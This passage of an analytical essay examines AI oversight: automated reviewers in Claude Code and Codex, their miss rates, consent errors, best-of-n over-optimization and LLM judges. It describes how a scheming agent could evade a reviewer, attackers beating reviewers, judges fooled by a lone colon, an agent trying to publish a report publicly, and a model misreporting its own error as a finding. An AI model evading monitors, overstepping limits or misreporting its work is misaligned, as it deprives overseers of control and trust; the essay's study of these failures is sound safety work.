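*Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, by the safety researcher Koopman (2026), argues that what matters is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash record covers that combination. In its letter to Markey, the company reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. We can't tell from this record how much the assistants contributed, or how often their advice made things worse.

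### Approval only after a person understands

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes a stricter kind of approval in his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. An AI would have to get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK." The AI might need to teach them the background and even quiz them. Schulman calls this a leash, although the AI would enforce it on itself.

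He thinks developers could start now, since it would already help if an assistant asked before spending money or giving a password to another website. He also calls the idea "deeply flawed." It would slow things down, so there would be strong pressure to remove it. He thinks a more serious problem is that once regulators were involved, workers would lobby them to stop AI from doing jobs it should be allowed to do. His example is the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied to keep them.

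The value-of-review rule suggests which actions could justify a quiz. Suppose a lesson and quiz cost $20 of a manager's time and raise the catch rate from 13.6% to 60%, while an ordinary review still costs $1.

| Average loss without review | Net value of an ordinary review | Net value of a review with a quiz |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.36 | −$14 |
| $100 | $12.60 | $40 |
| $1,000 | $135 | $580 |

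The 60% figure is a guess, and the quiz might raise the catch rate much less. If the AI seeking approval also writes the lesson and the questions, a manager could get full marks by repeating a one-sided account. Questions from an independent critic would be a better test, especially questions about how the plan could fail. Because the AI decides which actions to send to a person, a system with bad aims could treat a dangerous action as too minor to mention.

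Researchers have tested milder ways to make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals, with help from a simulated AI. Some people had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for its suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

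Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, which supports Schulman's worry that people would press to remove the limits on the AI. The experiment didn't test whether anyone understood the advice, and a wrong choice of ingredient had no serious consequences. A manager might put up with a quiz before a $10 million decision but would be much less likely to accept one before every purchase order.

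## Can an automated reviewer approve or block actions?

Claude Code and Codex now offer an automated reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a preview of the feature in March 2026 and recommended using it in isolated environments. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex the following month.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August, and announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. The safety data Anthropic published with these changes covers only Claude Code.

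An automated reviewer can fail in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic built auto mode mainly to stop an agent that is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. In one case inside the company, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it.

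The reviewer doesn't see every action. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order in which Claude Code decides.

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow a command, forbid it or require a person's approval. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for all Python programs, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.
2. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without review, with exceptions for sensitive files such as its own settings.
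3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks an action, Claude learns which rule it broke and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary permission requests again. Approving one restarts auto mode.

An automated overnight job may have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a job when the job reached the limit. Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

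The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removes the results because a file or web page may contain instructions that an attacker planted.

When Anthropic also showed the reviewer the explanations and results, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the least overreach but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

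Hiding the results can leave the reviewer without information it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job by its number, the reviewer may have no way to tell whose job it is. Anthropic has since made Claude Code look up some of this missing information itself. For example, before running a command that could discard a developer's uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer.

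### How Auto-review decides

In Codex, the reviewer acts only when the agent asks to do something outside its sandbox. The reviewer is also a Codex agent, and its only job is to review these requests. According to OpenAI, it sees a shortened record of the conversation, including the agent's visible messages and command results but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does.

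After a refusal, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to reach the same result by another route. It must either find a substantially safer way or stop and ask the user. The agent's turn ends after three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then reviews the request again and considers the user's approval, but can still refuse. Auto mode similarly has a category of actions it should never approve, such as sending private code or passwords outside the company. The user can go ahead with these only by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves.

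| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading files and most edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Does the reviewer see the agent's explanations? | No | Yes, the visible ones |
| Does it see the results of commands? | No | Yes, in shortened form |
| When repeated refusals stop the agent or bring in a person | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |
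| Who reviews by default | The model | The user |

Whether a reviewer is on by default (last row) influences how many people it affects. OpenAI lists the user as the default reviewer in Codex, so people have to choose Auto-review.

### A quick check and a slower one

Auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage blocks an action, the second stage reads the same record, reasons about it and makes the final decision.

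The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage blocked, and it can overturn those blocks. Adding it can therefore reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. Anthropic's March tests show this tradeoff.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions in employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
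| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number." The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the reviewer might miss a larger share of those. With only 52 cases, the true rate could also be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

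To see what these rates mean in use, suppose 10,000 actions go to the reviewer and 10 of them are dangerous.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 10 |
| First stage alone | 849 | 0.7 |
| Both stages | 40 | 1.7 |

The second stage prevents about 809 false alarms and lets one more dangerous action through. If each false alarm delays the agent by a minute, that saves more than 13 hours. This is a good trade if the dangerous action overwrites a draft, but a terrible one if it deletes a company's customer records.

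Of the 48 actions that both stages block, about 40 are harmless. Sending all 48 to a person would bring back much of the tedium that auto mode removes, so Claude normally tries another approach first. If the reviewer's misses are independent, it has only about a 16% chance of stopping all ten dangerous actions.

People may do worse, since a person who matched the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's paid testers would stop one or two of the ten. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had turned permission checks off, but Anthropic accepts that it may be a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully.

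### OpenAI's figures

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. This mainly shows that the reviewer rarely obstructs users, since one that approved everything would score 100%. Users approve nearly everything, so Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9%.

Auto-review correctly refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, and auto mode's miss rate implies that it caught 83% of its cases. These percentages don't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI wrote its test cases and Anthropic took its 52 from real sessions.

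The 90.3% also applies only to actions that reach the reviewer. Suppose 3 of the 10 dangerous actions happen inside the sandbox, such as deleting a file that the agent has permission to change. Auto-review would check the other seven and stop about six, so about four of the ten would go ahead. Auto mode has the same kind of gap for edits inside the project, although developers can usually undo those if they keep earlier versions.

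Both companies also had testers attack their reviewers, and some attacks succeeded. Anthropic's improvements cut auto mode's miss rate on one set of attacks from 12% to 7%.

### Did the user agree to this?

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. When one user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of the next similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

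Anthropic's configuration guide describes the current rules, which require very specific consent. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't permit a force-push, while "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action.

A user can also forbid actions in conversation. If someone writes "don't push," the reviewer should block every push until the user lifts the ban. But the reviewer has to find that message each time, and the message can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. A user who needs certainty has to write a fixed rule, which Claude Code applies before an action reaches the reviewer.

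Automated reviewers have the most trouble with vague requests. Ji, Li and colleagues ran the first independent test of auto mode, using 128 requests that deliberately left the limits of the job unclear (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave the same requests to newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

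In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files. Under the test's answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

Claude Code's automated reviewer approved 13 of 24 actions that exceeded the permitted limits (54%), and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). The reviewers barely distinguished these actions from permitted ones. Codex's, for example, blocked 7% of the forbidden actions and 10% of the permitted ones.

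These miss rates are far higher than the companies' own, but the test is much harder. Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so no reviewer could have known the rule from the text. The person who typed the request would probably have known whose files they meant, but that knowledge is lost when software approves actions in their place.

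Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| | Forbidden actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

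Claude Code's figure for the original requests is 67% here instead of 54% because its reviewer answered some of the same questions differently the second time.

The added sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents restarted the tasks with it, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. Stating the limits is therefore worth the effort even for users who trust the reviewer. But the researchers took their sentences from the answer key, so the stated limits were complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits, especially ones that seem too obvious to mention.

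A stronger reviewing model didn't solve the problem. Codex's reviewer missed 82 of the 84 forbidden actions with the stronger model and 77 with its usual one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

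The reviewer also made some errors after correctly identifying the limits. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorized and medium risk, then approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. That may be a reasonable way to judge danger, but the medium rating would matter little to a colleague who lost files.

### Reading a command or watching what it does

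The reviewer's restricted view matters more once the user has stated the limits. Yang and colleagues also had several models act as reviewers under a common procedure. Even with the limits stated, the models approved 60% of the forbidden job cancellations when they couldn't see the results of earlier commands, and 4% when they could. A command that cancels a job may contain only the job's number, so a reviewer may need the results of an earlier search to see who owns the job.

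This is evidence against auto mode's practice of hiding results from the reviewer. But the comparison didn't include instructions planted in those results, which are Anthropic's main reason for hiding them. Giving the reviewer selected facts, such as who owns a job, might provide much of the benefit with less risk.

Even a reviewer that sees the whole conversation may not know what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command removes only temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another.

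Their system, Caper, runs each command in a closed-off container after saving a copy of the container's state. It records which files changed and what the command tried to send over the network, and gives the reviewer a short report. Caper keeps the result if the reviewer approves and otherwise restores the saved copy.

Of 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a harmful tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. One of the six systems was Anthropic's auto mode, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so its result doesn't measure the actual product.

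Trying a command first works only if the computer can undo it. Restoring a saved copy won't unsend an email or reverse a payment, so Caper cuts off outside network access while the command runs. For actions that affect the outside world, the reviewer still has to predict the result.

### Did auto mode reduce harm in real work?

Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison comes closer to measuring how often real users suffer damage than tests on selected actions, which can't show that rate.

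But these are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If Anthropic's safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally harmful. Auto mode sessions might be flagged more often if they ran longer. Longer sessions would also give the agent more chances to do damage, so the comparison could be biased in either direction.

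Users' choice of mode can also skew the result. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action himself when working on live systems, where a mistake can do the most damage.

The model that graded the sessions rated the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, each from 0 to 10. Anthropic doesn't say whether clicking "approve" counted as asking. If it didn't, some of the "unrequested" harm in manual sessions may have come from actions that users knowingly approved. Anthropic also doesn't report how often people agreed with the model's grades.

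The gap appeared at every level of severity, so it doesn't depend on where Anthropic drew the line for serious harm. But the comparison is weak evidence that auto mode caused the gap. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence that auto mode catches obvious dangers more often than people do, because both judged the same commands. Anthropic could learn more about real work by comparing all sessions, flagged or not, from just before and just after it changed the default in August, because many users switched modes then for reasons unrelated to their task.

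### An agent that hides its aims

Both companies say that their reviewers reduce risk without guaranteeing safety. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look routine or do the damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

Anthropic points out that its reviewer can block a forbidden action whatever the agent's motives, because it judges the agent's actions and ignores what the agent says. This would stop a scheming model that broke an obvious rule, but would help less against one that knew the rules and avoided breaking them openly. Both companies suggest also monitoring the agent's reasoning, which might reveal a bad plan before any single action looks suspicious.

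The agent and its reviewer also tend to come from the same company. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the actions of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Models with similar training may overlook the same dangers even if neither is hiding anything. Drexler also lists similar histories among the conditions that make collusion easier. A reviewer from another company would probably be more independent.

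### A veto, not a choice of what to do

Some customers still keep certain decisions for themselves. A message to a colleague may be safe but not say what the sender wants to say. Vorwerck reports that a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but personally checks the comments Claude writes on colleagues' code.

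The automated reviewer decides whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user allowed, not whether it is a good idea. If an agent updating a billing program chooses a clumsy design that will be expensive to maintain, its edits inside the project don't go to the reviewer. A developer approving those edits by hand could refuse them just because they wanted a different design.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. This gives developers fewer chances to choose between designs, though they can still ask for a plan first or reject the finished code. The Nuro engineer once started an agent in auto mode at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting in the morning, but someone still had to decide whether any of them was worth using.

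## Can an automated judge pick the best option?

The Nuro engineer who woke up to three pull requests could have asked another model which one to use. That model would be an automated judge, which is any model or program that scores or ranks proposals in place of a person.

Picking the best option is harder to automate than blocking a harmful one. A reviewer can block a command that deletes a database with little information about what the user is building. Choosing between two safe designs requires knowing whether this user would give up some speed for code that a new colleague can read. Bad picks also do more widespread damage, because a judge with odd preferences affects every result, while a reviewer that never blocks anything leaves the agent's ordinary work unchanged.

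### Acting on a predicted rating

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed an agent, Arthur, that chooses each action by estimating how a person, Hugh, would rate every possible action if he thought about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of Christiano's essay, presents this as an alternative to machines that pursue goals of their own.

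Someone who gives an agent a goal has to be sure that anything the agent might do to reach it is acceptable, which in principle means evaluating the whole future. Rating a single action is much easier. If Hugh's ratings are slightly off, he can notice the results and rate later actions differently. Arthur would allow this correction as long as he predicts that Hugh would rate resisting it poorly.

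This isn't options-based deployment, because Hugh never sees the options. Arthur can therefore act thousands of times a day, but Hugh's control is only as good as Arthur's predictions. Suppose an assistant predicts that its manager would rate three replies to a customer's complaint at 7.1, 7.8 and 6.5, and sends the second. If the assistant doesn't know that the manager promised the customer a refund over the phone, its predicted ratings are wrong and nobody sees the other two replies.

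A follow-up essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, defines a good action as one that the operator would consider good "upon reflection," which excludes actions that look good only at first glance. But developers can't observe what someone would think after long reflection, so they have to train the system on ratings people have actually given, often in a hurry. A thorough search for highly rated actions may also find one that the operator would rate highly by mistake. Christiano thought goal-directed agents had equally serious versions of these problems.

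### Generating many answers and keeping one

Best-of-n is the simplest form of automated selection in use today. A model writes n answers to the same request, a judge scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The judge is often a reward model, which developers train to predict people's ratings. Unlike Arthur, the judge compares only the answers that the first model wrote.

The expected quality of the pick follows from the formula for picking from a list, with the judge's accuracy in place of the person's. A second formula measures how different the selected answers are from what the model would ordinarily write. This difference, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

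log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms. To derive it, rank every answer the model could write by its score, and let u be the share of answers that a given answer beats. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers lands near u with density n × u^(n−1), since any of the n answers can be the best and the other n − 1 must fall below it. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over selected answers. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/n.

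The formula doesn't depend on what the judge prefers, so it gives the same divergence for picking the most accurate of 100 answers as for picking the most flattering. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula gives only an upper limit when the same answer can come up more than once. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, picking from 100 copies leaves the divergence at zero.

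Divergence grows slowly with n, but it can be enough to make a good judge choose badly. Suppose an automated judge picks among factory designs, and its scores for ordinary designs correlate at 0.8 with their true quality. One design in 1,000 omits a safety valve, which makes it 10 standard deviations worse than average. The judge gives any such design the top score because it is so cheap.

| Designs generated | Divergence | Chance that the pick lacks the valve | Average true quality of the pick |
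|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | −5.4 |

The judge's score rises with every row, while true quality peaks at about 30 designs and then falls. The judge is the same throughout, but a longer search is more likely to find designs it scores too highly. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human preferences, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and let the smaller ones pick the best of up to 60,000 answers. If d is the square root of the divergence, the large model's score for the pick followed the curve

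d × (α − β × d).

α is the initial benefit of selection, and β is how quickly the judge's errors offset it. Quality is highest when d equals α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.4 (invented values), the peak is at 12 answers. Halving β moves the peak to about 1,400 answers and doubles its height. Quality declined less with larger judges and with judges trained on more data. No person rated the answers, so the experiment doesn't show when people would have noticed the decline.

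Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that averaging several reward models led to less over-optimization than using a single one, but some remained because all the models shared some errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can get worse when n is too large. They also give a more cautious way to use the scores, with results that don't decline as n grows.

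### When a program can settle the matter

Over-optimization needs a judge that makes mistakes. If a computer can check an answer with certainty, more attempts can only help.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean rejects a proof with a gap however convincing it looks,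 so it doesn't matter how many failed attempts came first.

People still had to decide what to prove. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. If the statement covered only the zeros on that line, the proof would be trivial and Lean would accept it. A person therefore has to check the statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions, which is far less work than reading the proof.

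A 76,000-line version followed on November 25. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean accepts both, so it can't be used to pick the better one. A mathematician who wants to understand why the hypothesis is true would probably choose the shorter one.

Programs can also score proposals for problems where any answer might still be improved. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly. An evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

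The people who use AlphaEvolve write the evaluator, and a small mistake in it can spoil the search. The mathematician Terence Tao, who tried the system on dozens of problems with colleagues in 2025, described one such case. They asked for an arrangement of points in which each point had four others at exactly the same distance. Their evaluator accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny rounding error, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place. The result scored very well, but the mathematicians could tell it was useless because they knew what they had meant to ask.

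A similar search can now beat published researchers' code when there is a clear measure of success. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, that uses the code of 48 computer science papers with each paper's main contribution deleted. Agents had five hours and no internet access to write something better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 28 times.

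When a score only approximates what people want, researchers can hold some tests back. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to raise scores on public safety benchmarks by finding training methods that make a model less deceptive, less sycophantic or harder to misuse. The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in long simulated conversations and on larger models. The improvements carried over, and the best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

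Holding back a test protects against methods that exploit quirks of the other tests. It can't reveal a flaw that all the tests share, such as a definition of deception that leaves out misleading silence. The protection also fades as the researchers use the held-back test to choose between methods. If they tried 1,000 methods and kept whichever did best on that test, they could end up with one that exploits its quirks too.

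### Language models as judges

Developers often ask a language model to choose between options that no ordinary program can rank, such as two apology letters. The model's verdict can depend on things unrelated to quality, including the order of the answers. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 model judges on more than 150,000 comparisons. The effect of order varied by judge and task, and it depended strongly on the gap in quality between the answers, with order mattering most when the gap was small.

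Developers can ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the two answers the second time, and count a changed verdict as a tie. This removes most of the effect of order for a single pair, but comparing every pair among 16 answers in both orders takes 240 questions.

Model judges also tend to favor their own writing. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no fairer to their rivals and sometimes less fair. Part of this preference can be justified, since a strong model's answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified preference from bias by using questions with known answers. Stronger models were more often right to prefer their own answers, but when their own answers were wrong, they were more likely than weaker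 models to prefer them.

A judge from another company avoids plain self-preference but can still make the same mistakes as the model that proposed the options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If there were four possible answers and the models erred independently, they would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

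This limits how accurate a panel of judges can be. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time, but on 10% of questions they are all wrong together. A majority vote of three judges would then be right 87% of the time, and a vote of a thousand would be right at most 90% of the time.

Some mistakes are much cruder. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked models to judge whether a response matched a known correct answer. The judges often accepted a response that was only a single colon, or only an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". The researchers noticed the problem when a model in training began to produce little except such responses, because its judge rewarded them.

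Model judges can agree with experts, however. A Harvard working paper compared AI-written reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid human experts. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that an AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI's reviews in a large majority of cases. The AI judge's preference alone could have been favoritism, but the editors shared it without knowing which reviews came from an AI.

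An automated judge that agrees with humans on most cases can still be unsafe to optimize against, because the few cases it misjudges can end up at the top of a long list. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can produce research papers on their own, concludes that the automated paper reviewer it used can't be trusted in isolation. A review that also examined the material behind the papers found three kinds of failure.

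### Judging real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, most of which a program can grade. When people graded the models' work, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. Someone choosing between the models by benchmark results would have missed this 17-point difference.

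The models were also poor judges. They tended to rely on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. A company that asked one of them to choose between its own report and an employee's could end up with the worse one. But two Claude models analyzed a data center about as well as a contractor, so the weakness isn't the same everywhere.

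*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes errors of judgment by older models in an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that allowed the tested models too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused it. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. An automated judge that made the same mistake as Astra would have given the faulty experiment credit for a surprising result.

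In that round, each model had one attempt per task (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best of ten attempts might have come closer to the standard, but to find it, someone at Epoch would have had to read all ten or trust a judge with the weaknesses just described.

Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped basic charts from the test and partly automated making them. Other measurements of open-ended work still need people. In the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, human evaluators compare every result with a professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

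### Code that passes its tests

Software is harder to judge automatically than a proof but easier than a research report. A program can test whether code works, but the tests are rarely complete, and people also care how the code is written.

Incomplete tests limit how accurate best-of-n can be. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a task are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. If the system keeps trying until an attempt passes, it ends up with correct code 80% of the time, no matter how many attempts that takes. On a harder task, where 2% of attempts are correct and 4% are wrong but pass, it ends up with correct code only 33% of the time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws*.

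A model that reads the code can catch some of what the tests miss. OpenAI trained a version of its coding model to review pull requests and comment on possible bugs. It can look through the whole project and run code. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they trained it to make fewer but more reliable comments, because developers ignore a noisy reviewer. A comment is worth making when

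chance it is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

is above zero. Suppose a developer needs three minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment about a bug that would take an hour to fix later is worthwhile if it has at least a 12% chance of being right. A comment about a matter of style that would save five minutes has to be right 80% of the time.

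Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex. The reviewer may be worse at finding mistakes made by a model like itself, or developers may take less care with code they didn't write. In a separate test on known bugs, cutting the reviewer's thinking time also reduced its performance more on Codex's code than on code written by people. That test included only problems that people had confirmed, so it can't measure how many bugs both the reviewer and people missed.

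Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same judge to train a coding model and to review its work. A model trained to score well with a judge may write code that the judge can no longer assess fairly. They also worry that teams will treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

The reviewer can point out a bug in each of three pull requests, but a person still has to decide which one the project should adopt. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to capture that decision in a benchmark called FrontierCode, which grades whether a project's maintainers would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and grading rules, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

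A program applies the rules wherever possible. It runs tests of the new code, checks that the change doesn't touch unrelated files, and runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. A language model grades matters of taste, such as whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. Some rules are blocking, meaning a change that breaks one scores zero.

In one task, an agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the right message, so an ordinary test would pass. But if a developer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would stay on the screen. The maintainer made it a blocking rule that the whole warning must go through the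 function.

The maintainers also tried to cheat their own rules. Each one wrote a bad solution that might pass and a good but unusual one that might fail, then corrected the rules if the bad one passed or the good one failed. They asked Devin to look for further loopholes. This is a sensible precaution against over-optimization, though it removes only the loopholes that the maintainers or Devin find.

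Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger tasks and 43% more blocking rules. Some rules test whether an agent fixes every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at the October launch with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A change that passes every blocking rule can still lose points for style, so these scores aren't the shares of changes that a maintainer would merge. The share that passes is at least as high as the score.

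Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI reviewed the previous version in *FrontierCode 1.1* and gave the verdict "Not enough info."

FrontierCode shows that an automated judge can apply subtle preferences once an expert has written them down. Spending forty hours of an expert's time on this is reasonable for a task that will be used to grade dozens of models, but it makes no sense for choosing among three pull requests that the engineer could read in an hour.

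### Checking the judge with a sample

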